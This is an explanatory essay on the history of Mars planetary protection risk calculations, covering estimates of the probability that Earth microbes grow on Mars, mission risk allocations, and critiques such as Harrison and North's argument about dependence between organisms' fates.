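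Four reductions seem a cautious estimate for the exposed surfaces. Hall gives a rule that D-values grow tenfold for every 21 °C drop in temperature, which makes them 4.3 times as long at 111.7 °C as at 125 °C. At that rate, thirty hours should produce about fourteen reductions on exposed surfaces, seven between joined surfaces and only 1.4 inside materials. The project had found a few unusually heat-resistant microbes, which it called "hardy organisms", and they may be one reason it claimed only four. With so few reductions inside materials, a single heating was not enough. Engineers had already heated components before assembly, which reduced the buried spores and allowed a shorter final treatment.

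A lander carrying thirty living spores would have far exceeded COSPAR's 1964 limit on organisms aboard. Viking's limit applied to contamination instead, so the project could also account for the chance that a surviving spore would never grow. NASA set the probability of growth, Pg, at 10^-6 for Viking. If every other factor is 1, thirty surface spores give a probability of contamination, Pc, of 3 × 10^-5, which is within the allocation of 10^-4. Without heating, 300,000 spores give a Pc of 0.3, which is 3,000 times the allocation. The National Academies state that this value of Pg required heat sterilization for the lander but not for the orbiter.

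The landers were heated to protect their life-detection experiment as well as to satisfy the formula. The biologists wanted the chance of contaminating the experiment to stay below 1 in a million, and they assumed any microbe inside the instrument would grow. When officials discussed lowering Pg for Mars to 10^-9, the project found that the planetary limit would no longer require sterilizing the lander, but it decided to sterilize anyway to protect the experiment.

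### Forecasting the number of missions

To divide the permitted risk of 10^-3, someone had to predict how many missions would share it. Suppose each mission gets an equal share and uses all of it. The table compares a programme of 60 missions with one of six, using these numbers only for illustration.

| Missions expected | Missions flown | Allocation for each | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 1.7 × 10^-5 | 10^-3 |
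| 60 | 6 | 1.7 × 10^-5 | 10^-4 |
| 6 | 6 | 1.7 × 10^-4 | 10^-3 |
| 6 | 60 | 1.7 × 10^-4 | 10^-2 |

If governments cancel 54 of the 60 missions, the six that fly use only a tenth of the permitted risk, and their teams have paid for extra sterilization to leave room for missions that never fly. If the officer expects six missions and allots each a sixth of the permitted risk, but 60 fly with that allotment, the total risk is ten times the limit.

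A correct forecast of six missions would have given each one ten times the allocation. For the invented lander above, with its original division of risk, this would raise the limit on buried spores from 10,000 to 100,000 and halve the heating time to five hours, without any change in the lander or Mars.

Revising the forecast partway through would keep the total within the limit but treat similar missions very differently. Suppose three missions have flown under a forecast of 60 missions when the officer learns that only three more will follow. Those three can share the remaining 57/60 of the permitted risk, so each would get 3.2 × 10^-4, nineteen times as much as each of the first three.

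Published forecasts differed in the number of missions and the period they covered. Sagan and Coleman allowed for 60 landers and 30 other craft before astronauts arrived. Light and colleagues, whom the National Academies cite, expected 64 flights towards Mars between 1966 and 2000. Dividing a permitted risk of 10^-3 equally among 64 flights gives each 1.6 × 10^-5, about a sixth of what each Viking received. The American share was enough for only four missions with allocations as large as Viking's.

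Barengoltz and colleagues list this dependence on future missions as one of the calculation's inherent weaknesses. In 1981 they reported that plans for new missions to Mars had slipped to the 1990s. The period of biological exploration that COSPAR had assumed in 1969 would be over by then.

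## The probability of growth

The probability of growth, Pg, is the chance that one living Earth microbe released on another body survives and multiplies there. Estimates for Mars ranged from 1 in 100 in 1965 to less than 1 in 10 billion in 1978, varying far more than the forecasts of mission numbers.

The estimates do not all describe the same event. Sagan and Coleman's M, an early version of Pg, required the microbe's descendants to contaminate a significant area. In 1970 a review by the Space Science Board, a National Research Council body that advised NASA, estimated the chance of "growth and spreading". The contamination formula requires only that the microbe grow and multiply. If a microbe divided a few times in the shade of a lander and its descendants then died out, that would count as growth under the formula but would not meet the other two definitions. The probability also depends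 on whether the microbe lands at an average spot on Mars or at the kind of site biologists would choose for a landing.

### What an estimate requires

The 1970 review listed what the hardiest Earth microbes would need, and the National Research Council's *Excerpts from the 1978 Report* (1978) repeats the list:

- a water activity of at least 0.95, on a scale where pure water scores 1 and dissolved salt lowers the score
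- a temperature of at least 0 °C for half an hour a day
- small amounts of soluble nitrogen, sulphur, phosphorus and carbon, or light in place of some of these
- a pH between 5 and 8
- shielding that weakens ultraviolet light more than a thousandfold
- no chemicals that block metabolism

A microbe needs all of these in one place at nearly the same time.

Liquid water is the hardest to find. Pure water cannot stay liquid for long at Martian temperatures and pressures. Some salts keep water liquid below −30 °C, but they also lower its water activity. Salty water in equilibrium with ice has a water activity of 0.87 at −14 °C and 0.82 at −20 °C, while most microbes need more than 0.9. A brine that stays liquid at these temperatures is therefore too salty for almost every known species.

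The probability of growth also depends on which microbes reach the surface. Most microbes on a spacecraft come from people and assembly halls, and heating leaves behind the spores that resist heat best. Sagan and colleagues asked whether any of the survivors could tolerate cold and live without oxygen. A dry spore can last through many Martian nights, but it has to germinate before it can grow, and freezing kills the germinated cells of most species. Summer soil at the Viking landing sites warmed to about −2 °C by day, but summer nights on Mars could reach −83 °C, so a microbe that grew at noon might die overnight.

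The probability of growth also depends on how many microbes arrive together, because a clump may survive ultraviolet light that would kill a single cell. But the formula multiplies Pg by the number of microbes as if each had the same chance. Conditions also change over the decades in which the planet is supposed to stay clean, and the 1978 committee considered these changes the most important unknown.

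### How one uncertain factor affects the product

The formula multiplies its factors, so if Pg could lie anywhere from 10^-10 to 10^-4, the probability of contamination would be uncertain by a factor of a million even if engineers knew every other factor exactly.

Measuring the other factors better hardly helps. Suppose that three of them are each uncertain by a factor of 10 in either direction, and Pg by a factor of 1,000. If the errors are independent, their sizes in powers of ten combine as squares:

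√(1² + 1² + 1² + 3²) ≈ 3.5.

The result is uncertain by a factor of about 3,000 either way. Perfect knowledge of the other three would reduce that only to 1,000.

When Pg is uncertain, the formula should use its mean rather than the best estimate, because the expected number of microbes that grow depends on the mean. A small chance of a high value can account for most of the mean. The 1970 review gave a best estimate of 3 × 10^-9, with less than one chance in a thousand that Pg exceeded 10^-4. If the logarithm of Pg follows a bell curve centred on the best estimate, with exactly one chance in a thousand that Pg exceeds 10^-4, the mean is about 9 × 10^-7, nearly 300 times the best estimate.

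NASA chose 10^-6 for Viking, perhaps as a round number between the best estimate and the upper limit. If the bell curve is roughly right, this is close to the correct value to use and contains almost no safety margin. It sounds more cautious because the 1978 committee described it as some three orders of magnitude more favourable to growth than the best estimate.

### The dispute of 1967

In *Planetary Contamination I* (March 1967), Horowitz, Sharp and Davies argued that Mars was more hostile than scientists had supposed and that the quarantine rules should be looser. According to the reply by Sagan and colleagues, Horowitz's group considered two probabilities negligible: that microbes would escape from inside a spacecraft, and that any that escaped would multiply. If so, sterilizing a lander's surfaces would be enough. That August, a letter to *Science*, *Contamination of Planets*, addressed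 the second probability, that of growth.

**Escape from the spacecraft.** Horowitz and colleagues argued that the wind would not wear a lander open. They calculated that sand on Mars starts to move at wind speeds of 145 to 250 km/h, while another scientist had put the maximum wind at 80 to 160 km/h. Sagan and colleagues replied that both calculations were too rough to show a difference, and that astronomers often saw yellow clouds that looked like windblown dust. Horowitz and colleagues also cited lucite, a clear plastic that loses just under a millimetre in a few decades in deserts on Earth. Sagan and colleagues replied that even that much wear would matter, because landers have crevices several millimetres deep that surface treatment might miss.

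Crashes were a more serious problem. Sagan and colleagues put the chance of a crash landing at roughly 1 in 10. They also thought there could be a 1 in 100 chance of an impact at several kilometres per second, which might pulverize the craft.

The release values that NASA later used for Viking suggest that both sides were partly right. Each buried microbe had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of release, but a lander with a million buried spores would still release about a hundred. To keep the risk from those hundred below 10^-5, Pg would have to be below 10^-7. The case for treating only the surfaces therefore depended mostly on a low probability of growth.

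Horowitz and colleagues believed that Mars was geologically inactive, which would rule out volcanic heat as a source of liquid water. Sagan and colleagues thought that water might still appear where underground heat melted buried ice, in salty pools, or when frost thawed after sunrise. The morning water would last for 15 minutes or less, but they cited experiments in which many microbes grew with liquid water for only that long each day. Tests in Sagan's laboratory suggested that thin films of water formed every morning in the Martian tropics. Sagan and colleagues argued that the usual value of 10^-2 might even be too low, because biologists would deliberately land where microbes were most likely to grow.

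Viking partly tested this. Soil samples reacted when the landers' instruments first wetted them, but not when they were wetted again. Soil that had recently been wet on Mars should not have reacted even the first time, so the National Research Council counted the result as evidence against liquid water at the landing sites. One site was at 22° north, so the result weakens the idea that films of water form daily in the tropics, although it does not rule out rare wet places elsewhere. Viking also found no organic compounds from Mars itself, and even under a rock it found signs of strong oxidants, which destroy such compounds. The new evidence favoured Horowitz and colleagues on the question of growth.

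Sagan and colleagues placed the burden of proof on those who wanted looser rules, because the estimates were uncertain by factors of 100 or more. They would not treat a combined risk of 1 in 100 as zero, which was reasonable because 1 in 100 was ten times the risk they would accept for the whole exploration of Mars.

But the same uncertainty affected the existing limit, which could just as easily have been far too strict as far too lax. Putting the burden of proof on one side makes sense if contamination is much worse than delay, but Steg and Cornell later questioned whether it is. To get the evidence they wanted, Sagan and colleagues suggested studying how spacecraft break up at different impact speeds, and exposing a mixture of bacteria and powdered iron ore to ultraviolet light to see how well dust protects microbes.

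The companion article, *Planetary Contamination II*, argued for relaxing the American rules for a different reason, which was that the Soviet probe Zond 2 might already have hit Mars and future Soviet craft might do the same. Sagan and colleagues pointed out that the two articles conflicted, since Zond 2 could not have contaminated Mars if microbes have a negligible chance of growing there. The arguments can still work as alternatives, because strict rules are pointless if growth is impossible, and the damage may already have happened if it is possible.

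The second alternative is weak, because one crash might not contaminate the planet. Sagan and colleagues compared Mars to a dry forest. They argued that if one person throws in a lighted match, others are still not free to throw in many more, especially if they look for the driest parts.

### Published values for Mars

| Year | Who gave the value | Pg for Mars |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Sagan and Coleman | 10^-2 |
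| 1967 | Sagan and colleagues | 10^-2, possibly too low |
| 1970 | Space Science Board review | 3 × 10^-9 |
| 1970s | NASA, for Viking | 10^-6 |
| 1978 | National Research Council, top 6 cm of soil outside the polar caps | Below 10^-10 |
| 1978 | National Research Council, deeper soil outside the polar caps | Below 10^-8 |
| 1978 | National Research Council, permanent polar caps | Below 10^-7 |
| 1991 | MESUR workshop | The 1978 values or lower |

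The microbiologist Harold Klein wrote a history of these estimates for a workshop volume he edited. The National Research Council's *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006) reproduces his chart and says that the estimates varied by ten orders of magnitude between 1964 and 1978. The values in the table for those years span only eight, so his chart must include more extreme estimates.

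Most of the fall, from 10^-2 to 3 × 10^-9, took place by 1970, six years before Viking landed and made the first tests of Martian soil. During the 1970s, biologists came to think that Earth life could grow in a wider range of conditions. The 1978 committee lowered the minimum temperature for growth from 0 °C to −15 °C and accepted somewhat drier and more alkaline conditions. Its estimates for the surface still fell, because Viking's measurements showed that Mars was even harsher than expected.

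The workshop was held in Palo Alto in June 1991 to prepare for MESUR, a planned Mars mission. *Planetary Protection Issues for the MESUR Mission* (Klein, 1992) reports that specialists in microbiology and related fields reviewed the 1978 values and agreed almost unanimously that they were either appropriate or too high. Agreeing on an upper limit is easier than agreeing on a number, because nobody had to choose between, for example, 10^-11 and 10^-20.

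### How the 1978 committee reached 10^-10

According to a footnote in the 1978 report, the committee calculated its value for the top 6 centimetres of soil by multiplying six estimates.

| What the microbe needs | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| Liquid water with a high enough water activity | Below 10^-2 |
| Ability to survive repeated freezing and thawing | Below 10^-1 |
| Protection from lethal ultraviolet light | Below 10^-1 |
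| Suitable organic compounds in suitable amounts | Far below 10^-2 |
| No powerful oxidants | Far below 10^-3 |
| Ability to live without oxygen | 10^-1 |
| **All six together** | **Below 10^-10** |

Multiplying these probabilities is correct only if each one takes the others into account. The committee believed that the oxidants had destroyed the organic compounds. Meteorites keep bringing in new organic matter, so a spot without oxidants would probably contain some. If the chance of finding suitable compounds there is 1 in 2 instead of 1 in 100, the product rises fiftyfold, to 5 × 10^-9. The multiplication does not establish that the true value is below 10^-10, although it could be, since the committee considered two of its estimates far too high.

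The committee believed that no Earth microbe could grow in this soil and that hospitable oases were extremely unlikely, but it knew of "no quantitative basis" for putting a figure on a probability it considered "extremely low". It supplied one "reluctantly" because NASA needed a value of Pg to work out how clean a spacecraft had to be.

Barengoltz and colleagues quote a stronger objection from the same committee: "The assignment of numerical probabilities to phenomena that are qualitatively unknown is inappropriate." The committee saw little value in estimating a probability of growth without knowing which organism was involved, how its metabolism worked, how many cells arrived, what other microbes came with them, or how the site would change. It wanted a method based on experiments rather than on what it called generalized guesses.

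The higher values for deeper soil and the polar caps partly reflect ignorance. The committee estimated that soil a quarter of a metre down reached at most −35 °C in the warmer southern hemisphere, 20 degrees below the lowest temperature at which growth had been confirmed. Its evidence for the temperature limit included billions of cartons of frozen food, stored near −18 °C without reported spoilage by microbes. But nobody had measured the underground temperatures directly, and the orbiters could not detect warm patches less than about 2 kilometres across. The committee gave the polar caps the highest value because it knew least about them. Its figures therefore combine a judgement about Mars with a safety margin, and a reader cannot tell how much of each figure is margin.

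From the new values, the committee concluded that a lander making a normal landing outside the polar caps would not need a final heat sterilization. It did not object to NASA sterilizing such landers anyway, provided this added no cost and did not affect the scientific instruments.

### The outer planets and compliance on paper

For Jupiter and Saturn, committee reports in 1974 and 1976 gave very different values, which the National Research Council compares factor by factor.

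| Factor | 1974 | 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Nutrients | 10^-1 | Below 10^-3 |
| Ability to live without oxygen | 10^-1 | 10^-1 |
| Ammonia | 10^-2 | Below 10^-4 |
| Growth in airborne droplets | Not included | Below 10^-3 |
| Avoiding air currents that carry microbes down to lethal heat | 10^-3 | Below 10^-3 |
| **Product** | **10^-7** | **Below 10^-14** |

The estimate fell by a factor of ten million in two years. A factor of 10,000 came from new information and more detailed analysis of nutrients and ammonia. The remaining factor of 1,000 came from a requirement that the 1974 report had not included. Adding it was sensible, because nobody had ever seen an Earth organism complete its life cycle in the air. But the result depends on how finely someone divides the problem, since each extra requirement can only lower the product.

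The 1978 report recommended values below 10^-14 for the outer planets. According to Barengoltz and colleagues, the board proposed this figure only because NASA had committed to showing by calculation that each mission stayed within its allocation. The scientists had concluded that the chance of growth was nil, but project engineers needed a number for the formula. With 10^-14, even a spacecraft carrying a hundred times the usual number of microbes would not exceed any existing allocation. A mission could no longer fail the calculation, so the result gave no information about how clean the spacecraft was.

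Barengoltz and colleagues also worked out which precautions different values of Pg would require, given typical spacecraft and allocations. At 10^-9 or above, a mission needed active measures such as heating. Below that, clean assembly was generally enough, and below 10^-14 no precautions were needed. In practice, a change in Pg mattered only if it crossed one of these boundaries. The Martian surface, at 10^-10, needed clean assembly. If the probabilities of finding organic compounds and avoiding oxidants are linked as in the example above, its Pg rises to 5 × 10^-9, which would require active measures.

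They thought the values still showed roughly how much scientists worried about each planet, even if the numbers were unreliable. They also thought the board would have preferred to recommend precautions directly.

### The 1992 sample calculation

In 1992 a National Research Council task group used the formula in an argument against it. In a calculation given in the National Academies' *Assessment of the 1978 Report*, the group multiplied Pg by Pt, the probability that a microbe aboard at launch reaches the Martian surface alive and gets out of the lander.

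For a successful landing, the probability of arrival is 1 and the probability of surviving atmospheric entry is close to 1. The group put the chance of surviving space at 10^-1 to 10^-2 or less, and the chance of release at 10^-2 to 10^-3 if workers took special care with the surfaces that touch the ground. With a Pt of about 10^-4, from the middle of these ranges, and the 1978 value for surface soil,

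Pg × Pt = 10^-10 × 10^-4 = 10^-14.

Dividing COSPAR's limit of 10^-3 by this figure gives the lander an allowance of 10^11 microbes. Over 100 square metres of spacecraft surface, that is 100,000 per square centimetre.

The table repeats the calculation with a Pg of 10^-7, the 1978 upper limit for the polar caps, and then replaces two of the group's other choices with more cautious ones. The group wrote that the product was unlikely to exceed about 10^-14, but the upper ends of its ranges give a Pt of 10^-3 and a product of 10^-13. The group also gave one lander the permitted risk for the whole planet, whereas each Viking spacecraft had received a tenth of that.

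| Pg | Pt | Permitted risk | Microbes allowed | Per square centimetre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-10 | 10^-4 | 10^-3 | 10^11 | 100,000 |
| 10^-7 | 10^-4 | 10^-3 | 10^8 | 100 |
| 10^-7 | 10^-3 | 10^-3 | 10^7 | 10 |
| 10^-7 | 10^-3 | 10^-4 | 10^6 | 1 |

Changing Pg alone reduces the permitted number of microbes a thousandfold, and the other two changes reduce it by a further factor of 100. Viking's standard before heating was 300,000 spores, which is below every limit in the table, but the limits cover all microbes and a spore count misses most of them. If the count detected only one microbe in a hundred, a lander at Viking's standard would carry 30 million microbes, which is within the limits in the first two rows but above those in the last two.

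The group called further attempts to estimate Pg "purely subjective" and concluded that multiplying so many uncertain probabilities was unlikely to give a meaningful result. The example supports that conclusion for setting an exact limit on microbes, but it is weaker evidence that the method is useless. If Pg really is below 10^-10, even a very dirty lander is unlikely to start a population on Mars, so a limit of 10^11 is less absurd than it looks. The group itself judged Pg to be "so small as to be of no consequence" and growth not to be a significant hazard. Both judgements are estimates of probability, even without numbers.

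Its reason for keeping landers clean was instead that dead microbes and their fragments could spoil a search for Martian life without growing, because instruments could detect single cells by 1992. The contamination formula counts only microbes that multiply. Even with a more accurate Pg, a lander could have passed the calculation and still ruined a later experiment.

The group recommended that every lander be at least as clean as the Viking landers were before heating, and that those looking for living organisms also be sterilized. As the National Academies later pointed out, a fixed cleanliness standard combined with a limit on the probability of contamination still implies a value for Pg. With the task group's Pt of 10^-4, about 30 of the 300,000 spores on an unheated lander would reach the surface alive. The lander would then meet the 10^-3 limit only if Pg were below about 3 × 10^-5.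 Every value from 1970 onwards in the table of Mars estimates is below that threshold, though the 1970 review's upper limit of 10^-4 is above it.

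## Whether the result was a probability at all

The disputes over Pg were about an input to the contamination calculation. A formula can also have the wrong structure, so that even correct inputs produce a wrong answer. Harrison and North (1973), of the Stanford Research Institute, criticized the calculation's structure in *The Probabilistic Structure of Planetary Contamination Models*, which they presented at a NASA sterilization seminar in New Orleans. They left the values of the inputs to others and argued that multiplying a number of organisms by Pg does not, in general, give the probability of contamination.

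### Organisms that share one planet

NASA estimated the risk from a lander by multiplying the expected number of living organisms that escape from it by Pg, the chance that any given organism starts a population. Harrison and North found no justification for this step in Sagan and Coleman, so they reconstructed one. Suppose k organisms escape and each independently has the chance Pg of starting a population. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − Pg)^k, which is close to kPg when kPg is small. Averaging over k gives NASA's product.

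This derivation assumes that the organisms' fates are independent. To test the assumption, Harrison and North imagined learning that every organism except the last had died. If the fates were independent, this news would not change the estimate for the last one. But biologists were unsure about each organism largely because they were unsure about Mars. Hundreds of deaths would suggest that Mars is hostile, so a sensible biologist would lower the estimate for the last organism.

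Suppose that 1,000 organisms escape and each has a 10^-4 chance of growing (Pg). If their fates are independent, the chance that at least one grows is 1 − (1 − 10^-4)^1000, or about 0.1. Suppose instead that Mars either kills every Earth organism or lets every one grow, and that scientists give the second possibility a chance of 10^-4. Each organism still has a 10^-4 chance of growing, but the chance of contamination is now also only 10^-4, because either all 1,000 grow or none do.

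In both cases the expected number of organisms that grow is 0.1. With full dependence, either all 1,000 grow, which is very unlikely, or none do. The product is therefore a correct expected number, but it can be far larger than the probability of contamination. Even a very small product may overstate that probability. If ten organisms escape under full dependence, the product is 0.001 and the probability is 0.0001.

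### The thumbtack

Harrison and North used a thumbtack to show why the chance for one organism does not determine the chance for many. A dropped tack can land in either of two positions, called heads and tails. A person who has never seen it fall judges the chance of heads to be one half. The chance they give to ten heads in ten tosses depends on what else they believe about the tack.

| Belief about the tack | Chance of ten heads in ten tosses |
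|---|---|
| It certainly lands heads half the time in the long run | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Every long-run share of heads, from none to all, is equally likely | About 9 percent |
| It always lands the same way, but which way is a toss-up | One half |

The 9 percent comes from raising each possible share of heads to the tenth power and averaging the results, which gives 1/11. Someone who had spent months tossing the same tack could reasonably treat the tosses as independent, but nobody had comparable experience of Mars.

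The same averaging works for microbes. Let q be the chance that one escaped organism would grow in the actual conditions on Mars. If k organisms escape, the probability of contamination is the average of 1 − (1 − q)^k over the values q might have. Even someone who considers q a fixed physical property of Mars has to take this average, because nobody knows its value.

Harrison and North drew a curve for an intermediate case, in which a scientist gives one organism a 10^-4 chance of contaminating Mars but thinks there is only a 1 in 100 chance that Mars can be contaminated at all. One way to represent these beliefs is to give q a 1 in 100 chance of being 0.01 and a 99 in 100 chance of being zero.

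| Organisms that escape | Independent fates | Intermediate case | Full dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0.63 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 100,000 | Nearly 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The columns differ in how much sterilization lowers the risk. Under NASA's product, each tenfold cut in the number of organisms cuts the risk tenfold. In the intermediate case, a cut from 100,000 to 1,000 barely lowers the risk, which falls appreciably only once fewer than a few hundred escape.

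The assumption of independence causes little error if a lander will probably release no organisms, because it will rarely release two whose fates could be linked. Sagan and Coleman's original limits for landers were that strict. The assumption became a problem when NASA allowed more survivors and relied on a low Pg to keep the risk down.

Whether life from Earth can grow on Mars also affects the estimate for unsterilized craft, whose crashes Sagan and Coleman treated as practically certain to contaminate the planet. If nothing from Earth can grow there, even ten billion microbes could not contaminate it. The chance that a crash contaminates Mars therefore cannot exceed the chance that Earth life can grow there.

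### What dependence would have changed

In *Modeling the Forward Probability of Contamination*, DiNicola (2026) recalculated the Viking figures at JPL with the project's own method and listed the method's implicit assumptions of independence as a concern. He found a probability of contamination of 5.6 × 10^-5 for each spacecraft, including 3.2 × 10^-5 from the orbiter and 1.1 × 10^-6 from the lander in its capsule. Without the final heat sterilization, the probability would have been about 0.25 for each spacecraft, or 0.5 for the two together. Almost all of the 0.25 comes from multiplying 253,000 spores on the lander's surfaces by a Pg of 10^-6.

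If the outcome had been the same for all of those spores, their risk without heating would have been 10^-6, a hundredth of the spacecraft's allocation. The calculation would then have given no reason to heat the lander's surfaces.

Neither extreme matches what scientists believed. The bell curve that fits the 1970 review has a mean Pg of about 9 × 10^-7, which gives a product of 0.22 for 253,000 spores. If all the uncertainty is about Mars itself, and so applies to every spore alike, the averaging formula gives a probability of only about 0.03. The product is then about seven times too high, but 0.03 is still 300 times the allocation, so the landers would have needed heating even under the corrected formula.

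The assumption could have mattered more for a planned Jupiter orbiter, the example in Stanford Research Institute's *A New Methodology to Integrate Planetary Quarantine Requirements into Mission Planning* (1975). The craft was to fly close to Jupiter's moons up to 50 times. To keep the total risk near 5 × 10^-5, the product of two probabilities had to stay below about 10^-6 at each encounter: the chance of an engine failure and the chance that a resulting crash would contaminate a moon.

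Engineers put the chance of engine failure between 10^-4 and 10^-2, and estimates of the chance that a crash would contaminate a moon were close to 1. The institute concluded that the orbiter seemed to need an emergency disposal system. It also noted that a crash might release between 1,000 and a million organisms, and that under full dependence the chance of contamination would be no more than Pg. If Pg were 10^-4, an engine with a 1 in 100 chance of failure would just meet the limit without the disposal system.

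### When a bad landing releases more organisms

Treating organisms as independent can only overstate the risk. NASA's product also assumes that an organism's chance of growing does not depend on how many escape, and this assumption can understate the risk.

Harrison and North imagined a scientist who knows nothing about a landing except how many organisms escaped. If the number is 1,000 instead of ten, the scientist might suspect a hard landing that broke the craft open. A craft that lands hard has probably also missed its target and may have come down near a pole, where scientists thought liquid water was most likely. An accident that releases more organisms may therefore also put them where they are more likely to grow.

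An example with invented numbers shows the effect.

| Landing | Chance | Organisms that escape | Pg | Expected number that grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, near the equator | 0.99 | 10 | 10^-7 | 10^-6 |
| Hard, near a pole | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10^-5 | 10^-2 |

Weighting the last column by the chance of each landing gives an expected number of 1.0 × 10^-4. Averaging the two inputs separately gives about 20 organisms and a Pg of 2 × 10^-7, and their product, 4 × 10^-6, is 25 times too low. This error would make a mission at the limit of Viking's allocation look comfortably safe.

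The National Academies later objected that the factors in the formula are often not statistically independent. The sample calculation in the National Academies' *Calculating the Probability of Contamination, Pc*, an appendix to the 2000 report on Europa, explicitly assumes that all its parameters are independent. The thumbtack illustrates dependence between organisms rather than between factors.

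### A measure of what people know

Harrison and North held that probability, at least in this problem, could only mean a degree of belief. Experiments can show how many spores survive an hour of heating, but someone still has to combine the results with judgements about Mars. Any figure for the risk of contamination is therefore a judgement expressed as a number. On this view, the thumbtack answers can all be reasonable if the people giving them have different information.

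The Stanford Research Institute likewise defined a probability as "a number expressing a state of knowledge", unlike a weight or a volume. Its report gives the example of someone who thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance of life on Mars before a lander searches for it. The lander's experiment would miss existing life one time in five, and would correctly find nothing on a lifeless planet 999 times in 1,000. If it finds nothing, that person's probability of life falls to about 1 in 500, although nothing on Mars has changed.

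The report used this definition to criticize how some planners thought about allocations. They pictured the permitted risk as a pie from which the quarantine officer gave each mission a slice. A mission that flew past Mars without hitting it returned the unused part. The report compared this to Russian roulette. After each harmless pull of the trigger, the chance that the player has just died is zero, but someone who keeps playing will eventually be shot.

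In the same way, a flyby might have a 6 × 10^-5 chance of crashing and contaminating the planet. Once it has missed, its contribution to the total risk is known to be zero. But if the officer decides in advance to reuse the allowance for 20 such flights, the chance that at least one contaminates the planet is 1.2 × 10^-3, more than COSPAR allowed for all countries together. The institute argued that planners must judge a series of missions by its total risk as it stands before the first launch.

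If probabilities are judgements, it matters how well people make them, and Harrison and North doubted that anyone could directly judge a chance as small as 10^-4. Below about 1 in 100, they wrote, people have trouble thinking of familiar events that are equally unlikely. When someone gives one event a chance of 10^-4 and another 10^-6, a listener can safely conclude that both seem unlikely and that the first seems likelier, but the exact sizes mean much less. Harrison and North pointed out that a royal flush in five-card poker has a chance of about 1.5 × 10^-6, so anyone who calls an event a one-in-a-million chance should prefer to bet on the royal flush, yet few people would be sure of that preference.

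They recommended breaking a rare event into a chain of more familiar steps and asking for the chance of each step given the steps before it. This keeps every question within a range people can judge, but the estimates for Jupiter and Saturn later showed that it does not guarantee a better answer.

Harrison and North then argued that if nobody corrected the assumptions behind NASA's product, it was "one of many possible numerical indices" of the threat rather than a probability. They saw nothing special about this index except that an international agreement had adopted it. They allowed that COSPAR might have wanted only a ceiling on the result of an agreed formula, in which case the existing standards would have been appropriate.

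An index of this kind can still be used to enforce a common standard, but not to work out how much a precaution is worth. Steg and Cornell, for example, compare the expected loss from contamination with the loss from delay. If the estimated chance of contamination is a thousand times too high, the expected loss from contamination is too.

### The reassessment of Viking

Harrison and North proposed replacing the product with at least three linked models. A landing model would list the ways a mission could end, such as a soft landing near the equator or a hard one near a pole, and give each a probability. For each ending, a release model would estimate the probability that a given number of organisms would escape, and a growth model would estimate the chance of contamination if that many did.

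The release model requires the full probability distribution of the number of organisms that escape, because the same average can give very different risks. An average of 1,000 could mean that exactly 1,000 always escape, or that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a million escaping. If Pg is 10^-4 and each organism's fate is independent of the others', the risk is about 0.1 in the first case and 0.001 in the second.

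Analysts could keep adding details about Mars, such as whether liquid water exists and how well dust blocks ultraviolet light, as long as the details helped the experts judge. This would also show exactly where two experts disagreed.

North carried out part of this plan with two new colleagues, Judd and Pezier. Their 1974 paper, *Methodology for Assessing the Probability of Contaminating Mars*, put the chance of contamination at 6 × 10^-6 for each Viking lander. They presented the result to COSPAR in São Paulo two years before the landings.

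Their inputs included spore counts, the effect of sterilization, the chance of a hard landing, the harm done to microbes as they escaped, and the availability of usable water and nutrients. They counted only microbes that could grow both without oxygen and near or below 0 °C. They also gave separate growth probabilities for microbes pushed directly into the soil, those that wind erosion freed from the lander, and those that vibration or temperature changes dislodged from its surface.

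| How microbes escape | Expected number | Chance that each grows | Expected number that grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed into the soil | 0.045 | 2.8 × 10^-5 | 1.3 × 10^-6 |
| Freed by erosion | 14.9 | 2.8 × 10^-7 | 4.2 × 10^-6 |
| Shaken off the surface | 0.11 | 5.3 × 10^-6 | 0.6 × 10^-6 |
| **Total** | **About 15** | | **6 × 10^-6** |

A microbe in the soil is immediately shielded from ultraviolet light, so it is a hundred times more likely to grow than one that erosion releases into a dust storm. Erosion still accounts for most of the risk because it releases far more microbes. Averaged over all 15, the chance of growth is 4 × 10^-7, not far below the single value of 10^-6 that NASA used.

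North and colleagues found that their result was about 16 times lower than the allocation of 10^-4, but that allocation covered the whole spacecraft. DiNicola lists a share of 2 × 10^-5 for the lander in its capsule, and the result was only about three times lower than that. The project's own estimate for the capsule, made with the old formula, was 1.1 × 10^-6, so the more detailed model gave a higher estimate.

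North and colleagues treated 16 inputs as uncertain to see how much new information might change the estimate. They found a 50 percent chance that it would fall below 10^-6 and a chance of a few percent that it would rise above 10^-4. If "a few percent" means 3 percent, those high cases alone contribute at least 3 × 10^-6 to the average, or half of the published figure. The estimate therefore depended heavily on a few unfavourable possibilities.

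The result was especially sensitive to the chance of finding usable water on Mars and to how many microbes would die before reaching it. These were among the unknowns that had made Pg so hard to estimate. The new model separated them without resolving them, but this still helped researchers see which questions they could answer before launch. For instance, they could test in a laboratory whether microbes that survive dry heat can also grow in the cold, though North and colleagues found that such tests had only recently begun.

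The model did not fully repair the structure either. It passed only expected numbers from one stage to the next and left out the landing site, which was central to Harrison and North's example. North and colleagues read the final expected number as a probability because it was far below one, although North's earlier paper had shown that being small does not make an expected number a probability. If all the microbes in each row of the table shared one fate, the total would be at most about 2 × 10^-6. For a sterilized lander, the structural fault changed the answer by a factor of roughly three, while the unknown inputs could change it by a factor of more than ten in either direction.

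In April 2026 JPL was building a new model of the Viking missions. The equation that DiNicola presented calculates the chance that at least one microbe-carrying particle contaminates Mars, using the product of each particle's chance of not contaminating the planet. This again treats the particles' fates as independent, unless the team repeats the calculation for different possible versions of Mars and averages the results.

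## Why the calculation was given up

By the end of the 1970s, biologists, engineers and decision analysts had criticized the contamination formula, but NASA still used it. In September 1981, Barengoltz and colleagues at JPL proposed replacing it. They thought the existing rules had "served well over the years" but no longer suited the missions NASA was planning or what scientists knew about the planets.

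### The argument of 1981

They gave four reasons for a change, which they considered closely connected. As premises, they are:

1. Scientists now thought that Earth microbes were less of a danger to later research than they had feared in the 1960s.
2. The spacecraft of the 1970s had found conditions hostile to Earth life almost everywhere they went.
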